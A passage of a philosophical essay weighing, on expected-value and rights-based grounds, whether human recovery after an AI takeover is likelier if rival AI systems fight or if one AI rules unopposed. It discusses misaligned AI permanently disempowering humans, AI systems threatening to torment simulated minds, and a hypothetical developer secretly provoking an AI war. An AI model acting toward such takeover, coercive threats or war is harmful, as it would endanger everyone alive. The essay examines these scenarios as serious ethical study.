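| Subordinate survival | 1 | 0.499998 | 0.099999 |
| Human recovery | 10¹² | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| *Expected value* | | *about 2,000,000* | *about 1,000,000* |

Unity now offers a better chance of both survival and recovery. It stochastically dominates conflict, so fanatics and anti-fanatics should both prefer it. If we swap the two chances of recovery, conflict is again ahead by about a million units.

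The fanatical case for conflict therefore depends on whether human recovery is more likely with conflict or without it. Both probabilities are tiny, nobody can measure either, and there are plausible considerations on both sides. Several independent systems are more likely than one to include a friendly system, as in the thought experiment about a 10 per cent chance of alignment. A war might also give people an opening, but it could kill the people who would have used it. A ruler without rivals has time to close every loophole, but it also has less reason to fear people and might allow them more freedom.

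Suppose someone is sure that the two chances of recovery differ by one in a million but unsure which is larger. By expected value, they should prefer conflict if they are more than 50.00002 per cent confident that it offers the better chance. At exactly 50 per cent, they should prefer unity. The extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk affect the choice only if their confidence is between 50 and 50.00002 per cent.

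### The many-gods objection

Pascal's wager has the same weakness. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue for Islam in the same way. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan distinguishes an ambitious form of this objection from a modest one. The ambitious form is the old reply that unbelief also has infinite expected utility if there is any chance that a god who rewards it exists.

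Duncan rejects this version because it makes the size of the probabilities irrelevant. Suppose an urn holds 999,999 black balls and one white ball. One lottery ticket wins if the ball drawn at random is black, and another wins if it is white. The first ticket is obviously better, and it remains better if the prize is an eternity of happiness. To make the arithmetic agree, Duncan replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number, H. If p is the chance of a god who saves only Christians and r is the chance of a god who saves only unbelievers, Christian belief is the better bet when

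p − r > f / H,

where f is what belief costs in worldly happiness, after allowing for the probabilities. This has the same form as the break-even rule for AI conflict. The worldly cost takes the place of the added extinction risk, and salvation takes the place of recovery. As the prize grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, until only the sign of p − r matters.

The modest objection is that nobody can tell what that sign is. Scripture gives some evidence for a god who favours Christians, though Duncan thinks it extremely weak. Morality gives some support to a god who favours unbelievers, because it would be unjust to withhold evidence and then save only those who believed anyway, and somewhat less unjust to save only those who respected the lack of evidence. Duncan puts each chance at a small fraction of 1 per cent at most, and doubts that anyone could detect a difference of a thousandth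 of a percentage point between them. If he is right, the wager favours neither belief nor unbelief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest a rival source of reward that is not a god, a supreme pleasure machine that rewards everyone whatever they believe. They also mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him. A benevolent AI ruler would resemble the machine, since it could provide a magnificent future without a human victory, while a war that killed the last people who could regain control would resemble the perverse master.

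The comparison with rival gods is imperfect, because people can gather evidence about AI through tests they can't run on gods. They can study whether trained systems show any lasting concern for people, or how long a data centre would run without human maintenance. So ignorance about whether conflict would help or hurt may be temporary for AI, even if it is just as deep now.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

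Fanaticism also has a negative form, negative fanaticism, which holds that for any certain harm and any probability above zero, there is some finite outcome so bad that facing it with that probability is worse than the certain harm. Someone who holds this view would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a one-in-a-googol chance of sufficiently many more.

AI conflict could produce an outcome like that if bargaining failed badly. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) points out that a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems would be a danger in its own right, and that aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it. Suppose one system knows that its rival cares a little about people. It threatens to create and torment vast numbers of human-like minds unless the rival surrenders. The rival refuses, to avoid inviting more threats,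 and the first system carries out its threat so that others will believe the next one. The rival's slight concern for people might otherwise have helped them recover, but here it gives the first system a reason to make the threat.

Give this outcome a value of −10¹² and a one-in-a-million chance under conflict. Its contribution to expected value exactly cancels recovery's:

(10⁻⁶ × 10¹²) + (10⁻⁶ × −10¹²) = 0.

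Conflict ends up scoring about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for unity. If the terrible outcome were slightly more likely than recovery, conflict would score far below zero.

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of avoiding this problem by limiting how bad an outcome can be, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Such a limit also encourages wild gambles. Someone facing a future already near the limit would accept a 99 per cent chance of making it a thousand times worse in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of making it somewhat better. Without a lower limit, as with the function 1 − 2^(−x/K), tiny chances of terrible outcomes dominate the decision. If K is 1,000, the terrible outcome has a negative utility about 300 million digits long, while the utility of recovery is 1. A one-in-a-million chance of recovery is then negligible compared with even a one-in-a-googol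 chance of the terrible outcome.

Some people defend this kind of asymmetry because they think preventing terrible suffering matters more than creating the same amount of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, a one-in-ten-million chance of the terrible outcome is enough to cancel the value of a possible recovery. On a stricter version, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so the value of recovery can't offset any increase in the risk of that suffering.

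But the asymmetry doesn't automatically favour unity, since a cruel ruler without rivals might torment people for as long as it lasted. Someone who feared this most could even see conflict's higher risk of extinction as an advantage. Recovery doesn't guarantee safety either, because people who regained control of powerful AI systems could do dreadful things with them. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a fully aligned system would pursue human goals, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. So a negative fanatic also has to compare tiny probabilities that nobody knows.

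### When the stakes are infinite

Nobody can be certain that the value of the future is finite. Beckstead and Thomas think that what we know about cosmology doesn't rule out infinite payoffs, and they show that a fanatic must become obsessed with them. A fanatic will already give up any finite good for a one-in-a-googol chance of a large enough finite prize, and an infinite prize is better than any finite one.

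The obsession becomes stronger with the added premise that an option is better overall if it is at least as good when some claim is true and better when the claim is false. It then follows that a higher chance of an infinite payoff, with nothing otherwise, is better than a lower chance of the same payoff combined with any finite consolation prize. The trillion units would then not affect the comparison between the two AI futures, and extinction would matter only through its effect on the chance of an infinite payoff.

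Standard expected value can't make this comparison. If both AI futures might lead to an infinite good, both have infinite expected value, however different their chances of reaching it. The philosophers Anthony Duff and Alan Hájek made the equivalent point against Pascal's wager. As Jackson and Rogers (2019) explain in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, even tying your shoe has infinite expected value if you might later come to believe in God. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) counts this as one of the two most compelling recent objections to the wager. If infinitely bad outcomes are possible too, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

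Anyone would choose an eternity of ecstasy over an eternity of mild contentment, but the standard calculation gives both the same infinite value. Jackson and Rogers think this is a fault in the arithmetic, not a reason for indifference. They propose comparing endless rewards by their probabilities and by the ratio between the rewards as time goes on. Finite consequences would count only when the infinite ones balance out.

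In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a more general method using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary number line to include infinite and infinitely small quantities. If each year of an endless future has a value of 1, the total 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number written ω. If each year has a value of 2, the total is 2ω. Removing the first year's value from the first sum lowers it to ω − 1, so a finite loss still changes the total. A chance p of a future worth ω has an expected value of p × ω.

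Suppose recovery would lead to an endless civilisation worth ω. If its chance is two in a million under unity and one in a million under conflict, unity's expected value is higher by ω/1,000,000, which is infinite. If the chances are exactly equal, the infinite terms cancel and unity still ranks higher, because its ordinary score is 0.5 and conflict's is 0.1. Ord's method therefore restores a ranking, but it makes it even more important which option has the higher chance of recovery. Conflict needed an advantage of at least 4 × 10⁻¹³ in that chance when the prize was finite, but any advantage is enough when the prize is infinite.

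The method also shows how much more a fanatic would need to know. Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could last forever on a finite supply of energy if it hibernated for longer and longer periods. Ord calculates that such a civilisation's value might be only about the logarithm of ω, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω. A civilisation that alternated between ever greater goods and evils, in the pattern 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, would be worth roughly plus or minus half of ω, depending on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the numbers. Ord therefore treats it as indeterminate whether such a future is good or bad.

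Ord accepts that the theory is still fanatical, and suspects that the remedy, if there is one, lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better to take the tiny chance of infinite value, but people might be permitted to decline. Beckstead and Thomas give a case that makes such a limit attractive. In their case, our distant descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for infinite value. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue as long as any doubt remained.

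### What a fanatic can still say

Not knowing whether conflict or unity gives humans the larger chance of recovery is no reason to think the two chances are equal. If they were equal, they would cancel, and the choice would depend on the ordinary risk of extinction, which favors unity. But if each chance is about one in a million, they would have to match to within about four parts in ten million before the added extinction risk could decide the choice. A better argument for cancellation is that a person with no evidence either way should be equally confident in both directions, which makes the *expected* difference zero whatever the true difference is. This works only while their confidence stays almost exactly even, and the considerations about loopholes, openings and friendly systems are likely to tilt it at least slightly.

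Perhaps it is more honest to give a range of probabilities than a single figure. Suppose someone can say only that they are between 40 and 60 per cent confident that conflict offers the better chance of recovery. If the chances differ by one in a million, the expected advantage of conflict runs from minus 200,000 units to plus 200,000. The extra risk of extinction is the clearest fact about the choice, but it shifts both ends of that range by only 0.4 units, too little to settle the matter. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it leaves a fanatic with no guidance where a more cautious person would have some.

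Beckstead and Thomas describe a possible solution that they credit to Bostrom. Whatever best helps our descendants to survive and flourish may also give them the best chance of achieving infinite value, if that is possible, because a flourishing civilisation is best placed to find out how. This is a sensible guide to preventing climate change, but it is less helpful here because people are five times as likely to survive under unity, while more of those who survive a war might be free to shape what comes next.

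The fanatic's best reply is that none of this is an objection to fanaticism. Pascal claimed that his bet was worth taking however weak the evidence for God was, so he had no answer when someone described another god. A fanatic can instead follow the best available estimate of whether conflict or unity makes human recovery more likely. There is some reason to think that conflict does, since a secure AI ruler could block every human attempt to regain control, whereas a war might ruin all the rulers. If the evidence favoured unity, the fanatic would prefer unity and be just as fanatical.

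This reply defends fanaticism but weakens the argument for conflict. The worked example assumed that unity had no chance of leading to a comparably good future. Because of that assumption, the chance of recovery under conflict was 2.5 million times the break-even chance, and the exact forecast hardly seemed to matter. If unity does have some chance, the fanatic has to defend a particular forecast about AI systems, which people who reject fanaticism can challenge on the evidence.

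A consistent fanatic would also want to find out more before either future arrived. If they thought unity and conflict were equally likely to offer the better chance of recovery, and that the two chances differed by one in a million, learning which was better before choosing would be worth about 500,000 units, more than a million times the expected loss from the extra extinction risk.

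## What is given up, and who bears the loss

A bet is fanatical only if it requires giving up something substantial, as Pascal gives up his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. It isn't obvious how much humanity would lose if AI systems were in conflict instead of united.

Suppose that extinction has a 50 per cent chance either way, and that only conflict offers any chance of human recovery. That chance then comes entirely out of the chance of subordinate survival. Conflict is just as likely as unity to avoid extinction and more likely to lead to something better than life under AI rule, so it stochastically dominates. Even an anti-fanatic can prefer it, however small the chance of recovery, because the chance is free. (Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can still use them to break ties.)

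The added risk can be slightly above zero. For a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, the person with bounded utility and K at 1,000 will accept up to 0.1 percentage points of extra extinction risk, and the person with logarithmic utility will accept up to about 0.004 percentage points.

Pessimists have little to lose from conflict, because a war can't take away more chance of survival than people had. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure that a ruling AI would kill everyone must think that conflict adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk. With K at 1,000, they should prefer conflict if it raises the chance of recovery by more than one in ten million. They are like a dying patient who tries a drug that almost never works. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) similarly likens building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian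 roulette. In the worked example, though, people have an even chance of surviving without a conflict.

The sacrifice also disappears if subordinate survival is worth no more than extinction. If its value, s, is zero, the break-even chance of recovery is zero, and any added chance justifies conflict. If s is negative, conflict can be better even with no chance of recovery. When s is −1, unity scores −0.5 and conflict without recovery scores about −0.1, because war is more likely to end a subordinate existence that is worse than extinction.

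For someone who maximises expected value, the break-even chance depends on how subordinate survival compares with recovery:

| Value of subordinate survival as a share of recovery | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| zero | 0 |
| one trillionth (the worked example) | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 in 400,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| one half | 0.4 |

### What life under AI rule is worth

The best-known reasons for placing a low value on a future in which AI permanently disempowers humans come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. Humanity could therefore suffer one without going extinct. It might stagnate, never coming close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could achieve, or it might reach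 that point but realise only a small part of the value available, for instance if the future belonged to rich and capable machines that experienced nothing. Bostrom considers such failures comparable in seriousness to extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes permanent human disempowerment under misaligned AI among them.

Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If subordinate survival counts as a catastrophe, the chance of an OK outcome is zero under unity and one in a million under conflict. Maxipok therefore favours conflict, even if war would make extinction almost certain. Bostrom presents the rule only as an aid to setting priorities, and it is a poor guide here because it gives no weight to whether the people now alive survive.

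Calling two outcomes "comparable in seriousness" also compares each with what humanity might have had. If the best future is worth a trillion units, losing all of it is hardly worse than losing all but one unit. But that last unit consists of people's lives, which can still include friendship, work and music without political control. Most people in history had little say over who ruled them, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives were no better than nothing.

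Derek Parfit's argument about nuclear war, which Bostrom quotes, gives less support to survival under AI control than it seems to. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because civilisation could continue for a billion years if anyone survived. Survival loses most of the importance Parfit gave it if AI systems hold the survivors down permanently.

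The philosopher Robert Adams thinks people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions, a more just society and the lives of their grandchildren. Bostrom takes this as a reason to prevent every kind of existential catastrophe. But it is a much stronger reason to prevent extinction than to prevent subordination, since people under AI rule might still raise children and write songs, even if they could never decide what sort of society to live in.

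Subordinate survival looks quite valuable to someone who cares about particular lives and traditions. It looks nearly worthless to someone who cares mainly about humanity's vast potential, and that same person will think recovery is worth a trillion units.

### How large is the prize?

If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ more people will live on it. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative. Biological humans could have at least 10³⁴ years of life across the part of the universe they can reach, or 10³² lives of a century each. If future minds ran on computers, there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even on the lowest estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation.

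In the worked example, subordinate survival amounts to ten billion lives and recovery to 10²². But if AI rulers kept a billion people on Earth for as long as it was habitable, subordinate survival would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, a million times as many. The break-even chance depends on both totals:

| Lives after recovery | Break-even chance if AI rule allows 10¹⁰ lives | Break-even chance if AI rule allows 10¹⁶ lives |
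|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Earth only) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | none, since recovery adds no lives |
| 10²² (the worked example) | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10³² (biological humans in space) | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10⁵² (minds on computers) | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ |

If people never leave Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of recovery is at most 2.5 times the break-even chance, and nobody can forecast an AI war accurately enough to rely on a margin that small. The enormous margins in favour of conflict come from assuming that people settle space.

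These are also estimates of what is possible, not of what would happen. A recovered civilisation that stayed at ten billion lives a century, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each one, could expect to last about a hundred more centuries. That makes recovery worth about 100 units and raises the break-even chance to 0.4 per cent. Bostrom thinks a technologically mature civilisation might be far safer, because it would have better foresight and a disaster on one planet couldn't destroy independent colonies on others. That may be right, but people who had just recovered from an AI takeover would still have to reach that stage, and they would already have lost control of their machines once.

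All these figures depend on the total view, or totalism. Bostrom adopts this view as a simplification that one could relax, and adds that it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet.

Growiec and Prettner use a scale that runs from the total view (θ = 1) to a view on which only average welfare at any given time counts (θ = 0). Multiplying a population by N multiplies its value by N^θ. If recovery led to a trillion times as many people as AI rule would, living equally good lives over the same period, then at θ = 1/2 it would be worth only a million times as much as subordinate survival. If the chance of recovery were one in a million, unity would be the better choice for any θ below about 0.47, and at θ = 0 even certain recovery would be no better than subordinate survival.

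The largest estimates of how many future lives are at stake are hard to live by. Tarsney detects "a decidedly fanatical tinge" in Bostrom's argument, which uses a figure of 10⁵² lives and concerns changes in risk as small as one part in 10²⁰. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) suspects that crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. On some of these estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths, so crossing a street raises the same problem as the tiny chance of spreading a new pathogen.

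### Counting only people who already exist

On a very different view, all that matters is how well things go for people who exist regardless of what we do. The 10²² lives then don't matter, and recovery is valuable only if it improves the lives of people alive today.

If recovery makes people's lives twice as good as subordinate survival does, the break-even chance of recovery is 0.4 / (2 − 1), or 40 per cent. Conflict can't reach that figure in the worked example, because people have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the war at all. Doubling the quality of their lives doesn't make up for cutting their chance of survival to a fifth.

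Longer lives would make recovery more attractive. Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only existing people, assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Better medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

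(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

The gambles with humanity's survival that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* seems to support all have at least a 3 per cent chance of a good outcome. The paper doesn't recommend taking even a 97 per cent risk, since the preface to an online version warns that settling which timeline is best would require considering other important factors. Suppose that people would live 1,400 more years if they recovered after an AI war, 24 if they didn't, and 40 under AI rule, and that all these years were equally good. Recovery would need about a 1.2 per cent chance for the war to match AI rule in expected years of life. For a one-in-a-million chance to be enough, recovery would have to give each person about 16 million years. A ruling AI that cared about people might also cure ageing, which would raise the chance needed.

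Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out most of what existing people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept a risk of universal death in exchange for a thousand-year life. Growiec and Prettner explain that a purely selfish person has no reason to fear human extinction more than their own death, since both end their life. But a person who cares about their descendants can take comfort in them when facing an ordinary death, and would lose that comfort in an extinction. So even if only the living count, extinction should be given some weight beyond their own deaths.

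The expected loss of life is easier to calculate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026, and JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) puts it at about 8.3 billion. An extra 40 per cent risk of extinction therefore means about 3.3 billion expected deaths, or some 130 billion years of life if each person loses 40 years. These figures average over the case where everyone dies and the case where humanity survives, and they exclude deaths in a war that humanity survived.

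On the total view, a one-in-a-million chance of 10²² lives is worth 10¹⁶ lives in expectation, or about three million for every expected death.

Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this should weigh heavily in any decision, but hesitates to forbid the risk on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms is controversial. The harm from conflict doesn't raise this problem, because a 40 per cent risk is large on any theory. Only the benefit depends on a tiny probability.

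### From the better bet to the permissible one

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as a claim about which prospects are better. Tarsney instead treats it as a claim about which preferences rationality requires. Neither claim settles what anyone may do to other people. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, describes two common reasons why a person might not have to bring about the best prospect. Doing so might require violating someone's rights or making too great a personal sacrifice.

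A fanatic could hope that rival AI systems will fight and still think it wrong to start the fight, since hoping harms nobody. A developer who secretly trained AI systems to distrust one another, in order to start a war, would expose everyone alive to a much higher risk of death.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* starts its human rights analysis of AI's existential threat with the right to life, because other rights depend on it. A right against every risk of death would be too strong, since it would forbid driving. But drivers impose very small risks on one another and share the benefits of a world with cars. The developer would impose an enormous risk, and if the long shot succeeded, nearly all the benefit would go to people not yet born.

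Consent could make a difference. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who at least asks a family before trying to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. Doctors also ask for informed consent, but this is hard to extend to a decision that affects the whole world. Giving everyone a veto would let one person block any large project, but without vetoes some people will bear risks they never accepted. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is central to the campaigns. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

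A majority vote would make the gamble more legitimate, though it is hard to see why the result should bind a minority who would die with everyone else. The vote would also have to happen before AI systems took control, when people could still vote to prevent the takeover.

### Can the stakes override people's rights?

Longtermists have an answer to the appeal to rights. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Greaves and MacAskill think that effects on the far future matter most in determining both which option is best and what people should do. They argue that when enough value is at stake, other moral considerations become small by comparison.

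Mogensen tests this idea with a well-known case. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers are watching, even though the total enjoyment that would be lost grows with every viewer.

Mogensen uses a spectrum argument, like the devil's series of trades, against the view that rescuing Jones is the better outcome. Sparing a large crowd a slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones, and sparing an even larger crowd an even milder pain would be better still. Eventually the crowd consists of football fans who are spared only disappointment. If "better than" is transitive, leaving Jones to suffer is better when the audience is big enough.

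The same series doesn't show that we *ought* to leave him, because "ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive. Suppose a train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, killing them, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person in front of it, which would stop the train but injure them so badly that their life would be barely worth living. But if your only options are to divert the train or push the person, you shouldn't divert it, because they would rather be injured than killed.

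Applying this to AI conflict requires explaining why a flourishing future life should count as little as an hour of football. One explanation is that a tiny chance of a great good is a trivial benefit. Each possible person has at most a one-in-a-million chance of living in a recovered civilisation, while each living person loses 40 percentage points of their chance of survival. In a working paper, Heikkinen finds that views which limit adding up small benefits in this way conflict with strong longtermism, and thinks longtermists should argue against such views rather than try to accommodate them.

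A safety measure that lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million would save about 8,000 people, and it would be wrong to dismiss those lives because each person's benefit was so small. It is therefore better to object to AI conflict because it wrongly imposes a 40 per cent risk than because each possible person's chance is small.

The essay *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies to appeals to rights by pointing out that moderate deontologists, who accept constraints on harming people but not absolute ones, already allow even the most serious constraints to be overridden. Many of them would permit killing one person if that were the only way to save a million.

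But the principle that Greaves and MacAskill defend is more cautious. As *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes it, people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, "there are no serious side-constraints", and the personal costs are comparatively minor. Starting a war that might kill everyone would breach a serious side-constraint if anything would, so a person can accept the principle and still refuse to start one.

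A longtermist who wants to justify the war needs a stronger principle, on which *expected* benefits can override constraints however improbable those benefits are. Killing one person for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people has the same expected benefit as killing one to save a million for certain, but far fewer people would permit the first. So moderate deontologists also have to decide whether a tiny chance of a huge benefit can justify violating someone's rights. They can deny that it can even if they accept fanaticism about which prospects are better.

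"The paralysis argument", a paper by Mogensen and MacAskill whose abstract Pablo (2021) posts, offers another reply to defenders of the constraint. It argues that many long-run effects of everyday actions are major but unforeseeable, so standard constraints on doing harm would absurdly require people to do as little as possible. This is a difficulty for anyone who applies the constraint to every remote effect of an action, but it is less of a problem for someone who objects to starting an AI war, because the deaths are a foreseeable result of the war itself.

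Longtermists can also argue that future people have rights. Floris (2026) thinks that distant future people already have some moral status as "expected persons", and that respecting their rights should be a key moral priority even though those rights are weaker than those of people alive now. This seems a promising way to defend concern for the future without relying on vast totals, but it does little to justify conflict among AI systems. The people who would live only after a human recovery have a one in a million chance of existing, so they hardly count as expected persons. Future generations under AI rule are much more likely to exist, and a war would cut humanity's chance of surviving to produce them from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.
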